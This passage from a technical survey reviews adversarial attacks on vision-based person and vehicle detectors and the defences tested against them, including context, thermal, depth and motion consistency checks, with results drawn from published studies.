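In a set of 100,000 images where one in every 1,000 has been attacked, UnMask would flag about 97 of the 100 attacked images and about 9,650 of the 99,900 unaltered ones. Only about 1% of the images it flagged would have been attacked.

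| Images attacked | Flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

If one image in 1,000 is attacked, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a hundredth of the measured rate, with no loss of detection, for half the flags to be real. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. Correcting the labels automatically would spare an operator from reviewing thousands of flags, but the program would apply its correction to about 100 unaltered images for every attacked one.

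### Rules about necessary and sufficient features

UnMask gives every part on its list the same weight, but a missing part and a visible one can differ greatly in their value as evidence. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) built this difference into KEMLP, a system they tested on traffic signs. It combines an ordinary classifier with separate detectors for features such as shape and content. These features can be necessary, meaning that every stop sign has them (such as an octagonal outline), or sufficient, meaning that only stop signs have them (such as the word "STOP").

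KEMLP does not treat the rules as absolute. Each has a weight, which the program learns from training images, and the system calculates a probability from all of them together. If $o$ is 1 for a stop sign and 0 for anything else, then

$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

Here $s_*$ is the classifier's answer, each $s_i$ is the output of a detector for a sufficient feature, and each $s_j$ is the output of a detector for a necessary one. Each $w$ is a weight, and $b_o$ is a constant for each outcome. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The arrow means "if … then", and an "if … then" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false.

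Suppose stickers make the classifier miss a stop sign, but the feature detectors still find the word "STOP" and the octagon. The constants are equal, so they cancel.

| | Weight | Score if it is a stop sign | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's answer is "not a stop sign" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| If the word "STOP" is there, it is a stop sign | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| If it is a stop sign, it is an octagon | 3 | 3 | 3 |
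| Total | | 6 | 5 |

The probability of a stop sign is $e^6/(e^6+e^5)$, or 73%, so the rules correct the classifier. Finding the octagon does not affect this result, because a stop sign must be octagonal but other things can be too. Without an octagon, the stop sign's total falls to 3 and its probability to 12%.

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on photographs of 12 types of traffic sign. The table shows its accuracy when the attacker adds noise designed to fool the classifier.

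| Budget | Classifier alone | Classifier with rules |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 4/255 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| 8/255 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 16/255 | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| 32/255 | 3.6% | 26.1% |

The rules raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5% against an attack that other researchers had designed for physical stop signs. The gain was smaller when the classifier already had a suitable defence. A classifier trained to resist small patches covering part of the sign scored 90% without the rules and 100% with them. All the scores in this test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used only about 40 images.

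As with UnMask, the white-box attacks targeted only the main classifier. Gürel and colleagues also ran black-box attacks, some based on a copy of the whole system, but an attacker with full knowledge of the feature detectors could have targeted the detectors directly.

They also proved when rules are sure to help. The proof gives each feature detector a truth rate $\alpha$ and a false rate $\epsilon$ (here not a perturbation budget). For a sufficient feature, $\alpha$ is how often the detector finds it on stop signs and $\epsilon$ how often it finds it on other signs. For a necessary feature, $\alpha$ is how often the detector reports it missing from other signs, and $\epsilon$ how often it reports it missing from stop signs. In the simplest case, there are $n$ detectors of each type with the same rates, the two outcomes are equally common, and the classifier is right on every clean image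 and wrong on every attacked one. The accuracy of the whole system is then at least

$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2}$$

With five detectors of each type, a truth rate of 0.8 and a false rate of 0.2, the guaranteed accuracy is 97%. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 33%, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

A second result gives a condition under which the system must beat the classifier alone. When all the feature detectors have the same rates, the condition is

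$$\frac{a_D - \tfrac{1}{2} + n(\alpha-\epsilon)}{n+1} > \sqrt{\frac{4}{n+1}\ln\frac{1}{1-a}}$$

where $a$ is the classifier's overall accuracy and $a_D$ its accuracy on clean images or on attacked ones. The inequality must hold for both. If half the images are attacked and the classifier gets exactly those wrong, $a$ is 0.5. With ten detectors of each type, the truth rate must then exceed the false rate by about 0.6. With four of each, even perfect detectors do not meet the condition. Fewer or weaker rules may still help, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

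Both proofs assume that the detectors make independent errors, given the true class and whether an attack is present. An attack that fools several detectors together breaks this assumption, as with the five part detectors that share a network.

The rules for a stop sign are also easier to write than those for a person. A head detector that outputs only yes or no would count a head under a box as missing. Features sufficient to prove that a person is there are even rarer, because a mannequin can also have a face, hands and clothes.

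### Checking an object against the rest of the scene

An object's surroundings provide evidence that does not depend on seeing its parts. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, give the example of a stop sign with stickers that make a detector label it a speed limit sign. Speed limit signs rarely stand at junctions, so a zebra crossing beside the sign makes that label suspicious.

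Their check, SCEME, works with the Faster R-CNN detector. For each region the detector proposes, SCEME builds a profile from the region's appearance and its relations to other regions on the same object, to other objects, to the background and to the whole scene. Each class has its own autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from ordinary examples of its class, so it reconstructs those accurately and others less well. If an attack makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, SCEME sends the profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs and flags the region if the reconstruction error is large.

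The table gives results on COCO for noise confined to one object or one patch of background. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attacked region has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1.

| Aim of the attack | Appearance only | Appearance and relations |
|---|---|---|
| Give an object the wrong label | 0.901 | 0.959 |
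| Hide an object | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Make an object appear where there is none | 0.810 | 0.886 |

Explicit relations help detect attacks that change a label or create a false object, but they add almost nothing against attacks that hide an object. Much of SCEME's success therefore comes from the appearance of the region. This comparison slightly understates the value of the surroundings, because a detector's features for one region already contain some information about the rest of the image.

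Li and colleagues also tested sticker-like patterns on COCO and obtained AUCs of 0.968 to 0.989. They added the stickers digitally, without printing or photographing them, so the results are not evidence about real stickers.

In the same paper, SCEME caught 54% of 1,000 attacked stop signs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 33% using appearance alone. At a rate of 10%, the figures were 93% and 91%. Relations are thus most useful when the system must produce very few false alarms.

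However, this rate is per region, so it can't be compared directly with UnMask's 9.66%. Faster R-CNN can propose hundreds of regions in an image. If an image had 100 regions with independent errors, a rate of 0.1% per region would cause at least one false alarm in about 10% of clean images. The real figure is probably lower because regions on the same object overlap.

An attack on one object can also make a genuine one look suspicious. In one image, noise made the detector mislabel a horse. The wrong label changed the context of the person beside the horse, and SCEME flagged the person. Li and colleagues say this happened rarely.

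### Describing the scene in a sentence

SCEME relies on the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so it does not work with detectors of other designs. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, removes this restriction by using only the detector's output. The method divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and turns the list of detected objects into a sentence, in which each word names an object and its cell, such as "bus, middle left". A language model trained on sentences from ordinary images then scores how plausible the sentence is.

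To calculate the score, the program hides one word at a time and uses the model to measure how well that word fits the others. The lowest result becomes the score for the whole image. For example, a street scene with a bus, a traffic light and a person might produce values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, for a score of 0.5. If an attack changes "bus" to "boat", the word "boat" might get only 0.01, and the program flags the image.

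The next table compares the checks on whole images, using Faster R-CNN as the detector. Feature Squeezing, an older method that doesn't use context, simplifies the colours of the image, smooths it and tests whether the detector's output changes.

| Check and image collection | Wrong label | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME, PASCAL VOC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Sentence check, PASCAL VOC | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
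| Sentence check, COCO | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Feature Squeezing, COCO | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The sentence check did little better than guessing when an attack hid an object in a COCO image. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the number of objects per image, which averages 7.7 in COCO and 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. Suppose a sentence lists four people, a bus and a traffic light. If one person disappears, the other three, the bus and the light still fit together well. The missing person has no word in the sentence, so the program can't give that person a low score. The program can detect the attack only if the absence makes a remaining object look out of place, as a rider might without a horse.

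This is a serious weakness for detecting camouflage, because streets look normal with any number of people in them. If the only person on a road hides successfully, the scene looks like an ordinary empty road. SCEME detects hiding attacks better because it also examines regions the detector has labelled as background, and noise that hides a person may leave such a region looking unlike real background. A cardboard box really is part of the background, so SCEME would be less likely to flag it.

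Yin and colleagues also left out images with a single object, which give the language model nothing to compare, though many security images would contain only one object. The check also failed to detect labels that were wrong but plausible, such as "car" for a bus. Yin and colleagues argue that such errors do less harm, since a driverless car would still avoid the bus. But in security, a plausible error could be harmful, for example if a camera labelled an intruder as a dog.

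### Attacks that keep the scene plausible

An attacker who knows about a context check can try to satisfy it. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests this against SCEME, which several of its authors had helped to build. The attack is designed to fool the detector while keeping the context profile normal. The paper sets SCEME's threshold so that it flags 10% of clean images. The table gives the results on COCO at a budget of 10/255. Overall success is the share of attempts that both fool the detector and pass the check.

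| Aim of the attack | Successful attacks that pass the check: ordinary | Successful attacks that pass the check: adaptive | Overall success: ordinary | Overall success: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 12% | 84% | 11% | 73% |
| Hidden object | 11% | 76% | 11% | 69% |
| Invented object | 19% | 86% | 15% | 57% |

On PASCAL VOC, the share that passed the check rose from 20–44% to 87–96%. The second aim made the attacks harder. On COCO, for example, the share of attempts that made the detector report an invented object fell from 78% to 66%. But SCEME's high AUCs came from tests against attackers who ignored it, and it lost most of its protection against attackers who took it into account.

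Attackers did not need the details of the defence either. On PASCAL VOC, Yin and colleagues built a substitute for the detector and the check, trained it on similar images and attacked the substitute. Between 87% and 96% of the successful attacks still passed the real check, about the same share as when attackers had full access.

In some cases, the attack changed other parts of the scene to support the false label. When it turned a car into a bicycle, the detector also reported a nonexistent person on it. The attack succeeded less often as the number of objects increased, probably because the attacker had to keep more of them consistent. A crowded scene therefore makes it harder to change several labels together, but also makes a single missing person harder to notice.

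These attacks could alter the whole image, which a person wearing a printed shirt cannot do. On PASCAL VOC, Yin and colleagues also tested attacks that altered only the target object. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 80% to 59% for wrong labels and from 66% to 33% for invented objects, but only from 86% to 79% for hidden ones. So limiting the attacker to one object gives little protection against hiding, which rarely disturbs the context. All of these tests were digital.

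Other researchers have extended the idea to attackers who know less. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) describes an attack that plans changes to the target and nearby objects using which classes usually occur together and their typical positions and sizes. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who cannot observe the target system's answers. It reports that attacks with consistent labels got past a context check significantly more often than attacks that ignored context.

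### Real scenes that look wrong

A context check measures how unusual a scene is, but a scene can be unusual without an attack. Yin and colleagues note in *ADC* that data of a type new to the check can also trigger it. For example, a horse on a motorway and a Marine somersaulting around a traffic circle are both improbable but real.

The published false-alarm rates probably understate this problem, because the clean test images came from the same collections as the training images. Suppose a set of 100,000 images contains 100 attacks and 1,000 scenes that are genuine but strange. If the check flagged half of those strange scenes, it would add 500 false alarms.

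Reviewing the detections that the check flags would be better than discarding them. People install security cameras to catch unusual events, such as a person on a roof at night. A check that has learned that people rarely stand on roofs would flag that detection, and a system that discarded it would miss a real intruder. Rules about how body parts connect avoid some of this problem, because a person on a roof still has a head joined to a torso.

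### Comparing what two sensors record

A system can check two sensors against each other without assuming which scenes are normal. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) compares a camera with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. Many driverless cars combine the two by testing whether the camera's box around an object overlaps the lidar's box in the camera image.

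This test is poor at detecting errors in depth. A van 2 metres high and 60 metres away looks as tall as one 3.3 metres high and 100 metres away. An attacker who can change the lidar box can therefore move it along the camera's line of sight and enlarge it so that it still covers the same part of the image. Hallyburton and Pajic calculated that a box could move by more than 40 metres while its overlap with the camera's box (shared area divided by total area) stayed above 0.9. A car that acted on the false position might not brake in time.

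Their proposed check compares a scene graph from each sensor. A scene graph lists the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as "van in front of truck". A foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model trained on images and text, built the camera's graph from the picture. Simple geometric rules derived the relations in the lidar's graph from the positions of the boxes. A program then matched the objects in the two graphs and looked for relations that disagreed. If the camera's graph has the van in front of the truck and the lidar's has it behind, one of the sensors must be wrong, even though the boxes still overlap in the image.

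The main example is a simulated street with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck. The two graphs agreed before the attack, but after the attack moved the van away, the relation between the van and the truck no longer matched. The appendices add two scenes from nuScenes, a collection of real driving data, where comparing the graphs again revealed a shifted object. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rate. It is a feasibility study in which the attacker altered the detected boxes directly and did not have to deceive a physical lidar.

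Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to wrong conclusions. The relations are also coarse, so a van that moves 20 metres but stays between the same two vehicles might not contradict any of them. An object alone on the road has no relations to compare. The foundation model was too slow and expensive for a moving car, so Hallyburton and Pajic plan to train smaller, specialised models.

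### Whether the same attack fools the checker

A vision-language model is an attractive checker because its broad general knowledge lets a developer ask it whether a scene makes sense without writing rules for every class. Whether it adds protection depends on the information it receives.

In Hallyburton and Pajic's study, the attack affected only the lidar and the model received an unaltered camera image, so the result does not show how well the model would build a graph from an altered one. If the detector and the checker use the same attacked image, the checker faces the same problem as UnMask's part network, which performed worse when the noise transferred well between networks. The two models may make different mistakes if they differ in design and training, but the developer would have to measure how often one attack fools both.

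A checker that receives only the detector's labels, like the language model in the sentence check, never processes the altered pixels, so noise can't affect it directly. But it also can't detect that "dog" should be "person" if a dog fits the scene. Giving it the image would let it detect the error but would also expose it to the attack.

Disguises raise a different problem because they change the scene. A man behind a fir tree looks like a tree to any model that uses an ordinary camera. The vision-language models in the *ChromouVQA* tests also had trouble separating camouflaged figures from their backgrounds. A checker could help only if it detected some remaining sign of a person, such as shoes under the branches.

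### A photograph that passes every check

Suppose someone mounts a good life-size photograph of a person on a board and stands it on a pavement. The picture shows every part, so it passes the part check and any rule about visible features. People often stand on pavements, so the context is normal, and there is no computed noise to detect.

A system that treats a passed check as further evidence would become more confident that the photograph is a person. Comparing the camera with lidar would not help either, at least with scene graphs of this type. The board stands where the camera's graph places it, and the lidar's graph reduces each object to a box, so it does not record whether the figure inside is flat.

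## Using temperature, depth and motion to reject pictures, dummies and decoys

A life-size photograph of a person has no body heat, no depth and no moving joints, and sensors can measure all three. The table shows what each test can reject and where it fails.

| Property | Sensor | Decoys it can reject | Decoys it may accept | People it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Thermal camera | A cardboard figure or mannequin at air temperature | A heated dummy | Someone in a thick coat, or anyone on a hot day |
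| Depth | Lidar, or cameras at two positions | A photograph, projection or screen | A mannequin | Someone far away |
| Jointed movement | Video camera | A cardboard figure or mannequin | A film of a person on a screen | Someone standing still |

### What a thermal camera measures

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and a thermal camera makes an image from it, often at wavelengths between 8 and 14 micrometres. The amount depends on the temperature of the object's surface and on its emissivity, which is the fraction it emits of what an ideal emitter would at the same temperature:

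$$M = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

Here $M$ is the power radiated per square metre, $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, $T$ is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and $\sigma$ is a constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$. *Dynamic Infrared Thermographic Evaluation of Facial Thermal Response During Face Mask Wearing* gives an emissivity of 0.96 to 0.99 for skin and about 0.88 for most textiles used in masks.

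Suppose the surface of a man's jacket is at 28 °C (301 K) and a cardboard figure beside him is at the air temperature of 10 °C (283 K). If they have the same emissivity, it cancels out, and the ratio of their radiation is

$$\left(\frac{301}{283}\right)^4 \approx 1.28$$

The jacket therefore radiates about 28% more than the cardboard. If the sun warms the cardboard to 28 °C, the two radiate equally and the contrast disappears.

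Real surfaces also reflect radiation from their surroundings. An opaque jacket with an emissivity of 0.88 reflects 12% of the infrared that reaches it. If everything around it is at 10 °C, the camera receives 0.88 × 1.28 + 0.12 × 1 ≈ 1.25 times as much from the jacket as from the cardboard. Reflected sunlight can distort the reading much more. *Noncontact Body Temperature Measurement*, a study of fever screening, advises against measuring skin in direct sun for this reason. The percentages are approximate because the formula covers the whole infrared spectrum, while a thermal camera records only part of it.

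The camera measures the temperature of the outer surface, not the body's internal temperature of about 37 °C. In *Construction Strategy for Flexible and Breathable SiO2/Al/NFs/PET Composite Fabrics*, a piece of polyester lying in someone's palm measured 27.3 °C, which was 4.2 °C cooler than the palm and 7 °C warmer than the background. At equal emissivity, that 7 °C gap is a difference of about 10% in radiation. The polyester was a poor shield, and the fabrics being developed in the study were meant to reduce the contrast with the background further.

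A thermal camera might not have found the Marines under their cardboard box either. It would have recorded the temperature of the cardboard and of any warm skin or clothing that showed at the edges.

### Comparing the temperatures of different parts

*Reduced CPU Workload for Human Pose Detection* explains why the simplest heat test, which accepts anything above a fixed temperature, works badly with a low-resolution thermal sensor. When a person is more than about 3 metres away, each pixel covers a larger area and averages the person's temperature with the background's. If a face at 33 °C fills a quarter of a pixel and a wall at 10 °C fills the rest, the pixel reads roughly 16 °C. The error grows as the air gets colder, so the designers set their minimum at 1.5 °C above the air temperature.

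A system that has already found the head and torso can apply a stricter test by comparing their temperatures. On a cool day, a bare face is usually warmer than the clothes below it, and the clothes are slightly warmer than the background. *Estimating Clothing Thermal Insulation Using an Infrared Camera* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2016) measured face and clothing temperatures separately on people indoors, so an infrared camera can make this comparison at close range.

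The next table applies both tests to invented temperatures. The threshold test accepts a figure if any part of it is above 20 °C. The pattern test accepts it if the face is at least 5 °C warmer than the clothing and the clothing is at least 1 °C warmer than the background.

| | Face | Clothing | Background | Threshold test | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a jacket | 32 °C | 18 °C | 10 °C | Accepts | Accepts |
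| Cardboard figure in the shade | 10 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C | Rejects | Rejects |
| Cardboard figure in the sun | 26 °C | 30 °C | 14 °C | Accepts | Rejects |
| Person in a thick coat, hood and mask | 13 °C | 11 °C | 10 °C | Rejects | Rejects |
| Mannequin with a heated head and chest | 32 °C | 18 °C | 10 °C | Accepts | Accepts |

The sunlit cardboard is warm enough to pass the threshold, but its dark printed jacket has absorbed more heat than its lighter face, whereas a real person's face is usually warmer than their jacket. The size and position of the warm area also help. An adult's head is between a seventh and an eighth of their standing height, so a warm patch covering half the figure is probably not a face.

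Neither test gets the last two rows right, because the mannequin reproduces the whole pattern and the coat conceals it. As with the linkage rules, the test should be able to return no decision when the face is covered. It would then not reject the person in the coat, but it also could not reject a cool mannequin in a hood and mask.

### Weather, sunlight and distance

Hot weather can reverse the contrast as well as remove it. *Human Detection Based on the Generation of a Background Image* notes that people usually appear brighter than their surroundings in thermal images at night and in winter, but darker on hot summer days. A test could look for a difference in either direction, but at some air temperature in between, the difference nearly disappears. *Reduced CPU Workload for Human Pose Detection* gives the difficult range as above about 32 °C.

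Objects warmed by the sun can resemble people in thermal images for hours afterwards. In *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones*, observers searched aerial images for test subjects and found more with a thermal camera than with a colour camera, and more at dawn than at dusk. By dusk, rocks, trees and paths had warmed up and also appeared white in the images. A building at the test site in *Thermal-Infrared Pedestrian ROI Extraction through Thermal and Motion Information Fusion* also had thermal readings similar to those of pedestrians, and the method used movement as well as heat to separate them.

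Rain cools the surface of clothing, and evaporation keeps cooling it after the rain stops. Someone in a soaked coat may show little heat except at the face. Cardboard and bare walls also cool in the rain, so the face may stand out more clearly if the person isn't wearing a hood.

### Detectors that combine visible and thermal images

Some detectors use a visible image and a thermal image of the same scene. The visible image usually has more detail in daylight, and the thermal image can show people in the dark. *Design and Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Dual-Spectrum Image Fusion Methods* (2025) merged the two and tested pedestrian detection on day and night images, separately and together. Nearly all the merging methods led to significantly better detection than either image alone. At night, the merged images revealed pedestrians that the detector missed in the visible images, and kept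 details such as a striped shirt.

Researchers often report such results as a log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over a range of false-alarm rates. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) reports this separately for day and night on KAIST and CVC-14, two sets of street images recorded from a moving vehicle. The usual test setting leaves out people who are heavily hidden or less than 55 pixels tall, although *Strip-Fusion* also reports results for heavy occlusion on KAIST. The visible and thermal images in both sets are not perfectly aligned, and a shift of a few pixels could cause a test based on parts to give a distant person's head the temperature of the wall behind it.

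A detector that is better at finding pedestrians may still accept cardboard figures. KAIST and similar datasets label real people in ordinary street scenes. If the training images contain no cool, person-shaped objects, training doesn't require the detector to learn that a person must be warm. In daylight, it could accept a cardboard figure based on the visible image alone. Testing each detection's temperature separately avoids this problem, because the developer can explicitly require heat.

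Another objection, raised in *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025), is that detectors combining visible and thermal images still recognise people by shape. Ono's camera identifies the material of clothing instead. It records four narrow bands of light, from blue to near-infrared, and a small neural network classifies each pixel as clothing or not, ignoring its neighbours. The training data covered 84 types of clothing and 35 background materials. The table compares the camera's average precision with that of the best ordinary detector in each test.

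| Test | HitoMi-Cam | Best ordinary detector |
|---|---|---|
| People in ordinary scenes | 34.0 | 97.8 |
| A person on a swing | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| Simulated disaster rescue | 93.5 | 53.8 |

The method did well on unusual shapes, which might help it detect a somersaulting Marine, although the largest ordinary detectors did slightly better on the swing. In ordinary scenes it often found only a shirt or only trousers, and merged people who stood close together. The rescue result doesn't show that the method can find people, because the targets were clothes lying on the ground. Such a camera might reject a printed cardboard jacket, which Ono did not test, but it would probably accept a mannequin in real clothes.

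### Attacks on thermal detectors

A thermal camera is less easily fooled by colours and printed patterns, but researchers have designed physical attacks that hide pedestrians from thermal detectors. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) used a board of small bulbs to reduce a detector's average precision by 34.48% in recorded video. A blank board of the same size reduced it by 14.91%, so a large part of the effect came from covering the person. In digital tests, the bulbs reduced precision by 64.12% and the blank board by 29.69%, so the attack was about half as effective in the real world.

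Two later papers report success rates for physical attacks. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) tested three kinds of shape at various distances and reported average success rates of 61.1%, 61.2% and 96.2%. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports 92.59%. Its attack also transferred well between detectors in digital tests on nine detectors and five sets of images, and defences that try to restore the original image had difficulty removing the pattern. Success rates and the reductions in average precision measure different things, so they don't show how much attacks improved between 2021 and 2026.

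Adding a visible-light camera does not necessarily solve the problem, since the survey by Dela Cruz and colleagues describes garments that work against visible and thermal cameras together. All of these attacks aim to hide a real person, so they don't show how often a heated dummy would pass as one. That is a different problem because the dummy's maker has to create a believable pattern of heat instead of disrupting one.

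### Telling a flat figure from a solid one

A person's nose is closer to a camera in front of them than their ears are, whereas every point on a photograph lies in one plane. Lidar can measure these distances directly. Cameras can infer them from parallax, the way nearer points shift more than distant ones when the viewpoint moves. If a camera moves sideways by a distance $B$, a point at distance $Z$ shifts in the image by

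$$\text{shift} = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels and the camera moves half a metre. If a person's nose is 5 metres away and their ears are 12 centimetres further back, the nose shifts by 100 pixels and the ears by 97.7. The difference of 2.3 pixels is measurable in a sharp image. At 30 metres the difference is less than 0.07 pixels, so the camera would probably not be able to tell the face from a photograph. A second fixed camera half a metre away would give the same shifts without any movement.

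The depth test has to check whether an object's points lie in a plane, not just whether they are equally distant from the sensor, because one edge of an angled board is nearer than the other. A curved poster or a figure made from several layers of cardboard would be harder to reject, and a mannequin has much the same depth as a person.

Depth can also reveal flat pictures drawn to look three-dimensional from one viewpoint, because a sensor that measured the distance to each point would find a flat surface. In *PHANTOM* (2025), such pictures fooled detectors in a driving simulator every time in sunny and cloudy conditions once the car was within 7 to 8 metres. *PHANTOM* argues that these attacks withstand changes in light and weather better than patterned patches do.

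An attacker can create false objects in lidar data by injecting signals that the sensor registers as reflections from something solid. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) checks for the shadow that a solid object leaves in the data, the area behind it that laser pulses can't reach. In tests on recorded scenes with simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians added, the check caught 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the genuine objects. It would not catch a cardboard figure, which blocks laser pulses and so casts a shadow.

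### Detecting projected and displayed figures

Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, studied figures projected onto a road or shown on a screen to make a driver-assistance system react. In one test on a closed road, a projected pedestrian made a Tesla Model X slow from 18 to 14 miles per hour. The car reacted to a figure with no depth even though it had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. A second sensor does not help if the system acts on the first without waiting for the two to agree.

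Their defence, GhostBusters, is a set of four small neural networks that use only the car's camera. Each network receives a different kind of evidence about a road sign that the detector has found:

- **Context.** The network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- **Surface.** It receives the sign in full colour and looks for unrealistic textures, such as bricks or leaves behind the picture.
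- **Light.** It receives the brightness of each pixel. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
- **Depth.** It receives the apparent movement of each part of the image between frames as the car drives, which depends on distance.

A fifth network combines the internal features of the other four and decides whether the sign is real. The first version, a preprint from January 2020, had no depth network and achieved an AUC of 0.99.

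With all four networks, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the false signs in the test without rejecting any real ones. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. When Nassi and colleagues added GhostBusters to seven sign detectors, the average success rate of the attacks fell from about 90% to below 1%. Under eight white-box attacks computed against the networks themselves, the combined system was on average more than 50% more accurate than the individual networks. Dividing the evidence among several networks therefore helped much more against white-box attacks than against ordinary projections.

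The lack of false alarms should be read with some caution, because the researchers chose the threshold that produced it. The test had 5,108 images. If half showed real signs, a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 850 could still produce no false alarms, even with a threshold fixed beforehand. At that rate, a car that passes thousands of signs would reject some real ones.

GhostBusters was also trained on road signs filmed at night, and a cardboard person in daylight is a harder case for most of its networks. The cardboard reflects light as a person does, its surface can be smooth, and people often stand on pavements. Only the depth network would provide clear evidence against it, and that evidence might be stronger than it was for signs, because a real road sign is flat and a real person is not.

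Similar attacks can affect face recognition systems. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses an optical illusion to make a face appear in mid-air, without access to the person imitated or the recognition model. The paper compares this with the projected pedestrian, since both attacks exploit systems that do not measure depth properly.

### Checking whether an object moves like its label

Video lets a system compare an object's label with its movement. Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built a check called PercepGuard, published in 2023. It works in three steps:

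1. A detector and tracker give the object a label and a series of bounding boxes, one for each frame.
2. A separate neural network, which never receives the image, predicts the object's class from the position, height and width of those boxes.
3. If the two classes differ, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

Suppose a pattern displayed on the back of a car makes the detector label the car as a person. The bounding boxes are still wide, and they stay in the middle of the image while the car carrying the camera drives at 40 miles per hour. From these boxes, the second network classifies the object as a car, so PercepGuard flags the label.

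On real driving videos, PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of attacks by people who did not know about it, with a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. When attackers who knew about it also tried to change the shape and position of the bounding boxes, the detection rate fell to 98.7% for the smallest patches and 85.7% for the largest, which could cover the whole back of most cars. It fell to 42% when the attacker could alter most of the scene apart from the sky, as with a powerful projector.

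Man and colleagues strengthened the check by adding the speed of the camera car and a lidar measurement of its speed relative to the object. They tested this version in a simulator against adaptive attackers who could mislead different sensors.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

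The extra sensors helped as long as the attacker did not control them. Losing the lidar made little difference, because the network could also infer relative speed from changes in the size of the boxes. When the attacker controlled all three sensors, the detection rate was lower than on the driving videos without speed data. This comparison is rough because it sets a simulator against real videos, but Man and colleagues also note that a network with more inputs can be easier to attack. They consider a synchronised attack on all three sensors extremely difficult in practice.

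PercepGuard was also tested physically, with a screen mounted on a car and with a projector. It caught 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive.

Other researchers have had different results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which presents a competing defence, tested it on 147 sequences in which attacks made the detector misclassify cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781, where 1 would mean catching every attack with no false alarms. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's boxes slightly without changing its label. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes attacked this way. It was not designed for that kind of attack, but the result shows how narrow its protection is.

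*FlyTrap* (2025), which studied attacks that draw a camera-guided tracking system closer to its target, reports the most damaging result. An attack designed to keep the bounding boxes consistent reduced PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%. This is below its false-alarm rate of about 5%, so an alarm would not have been evidence of an attack.

A cardboard figure standing on a pavement would also pass this kind of check, since its bounding boxes are like those of a person waiting to cross the road. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a check that predicts from earlier frames where each object should be. It detected 98% of false cars in lidar data, but the researchers left attacks that continue over several frames for later work. A cardboard figure would pass this check too, because it is present in every frame.

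To reject a moving cardboard figure by its motion, a system has to follow the movement of the parts. A walking person's knee bends and straightens while the thigh and shin stay the same length, whereas the parts of a cardboard figure carried past the camera all move together and the knee angle stays nearly constant. A system that required jointed movement would miss a sentry standing still. It would also accept a film of someone walking, though a depth test could reveal the flat screen.

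*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) estimates the parts of an object and checks whether they behave consistently with its label. For people, it uses the changing pose of the body. The paper reports that adaptive attacks had to alter the image 30 times as strongly as earlier attacks on tracking systems. To test the check, *FlyTrap* had to train its own version of the pose model because the original was not available, so the original system still lacks an independent test.

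### Military decoys that imitate heat and radar signals

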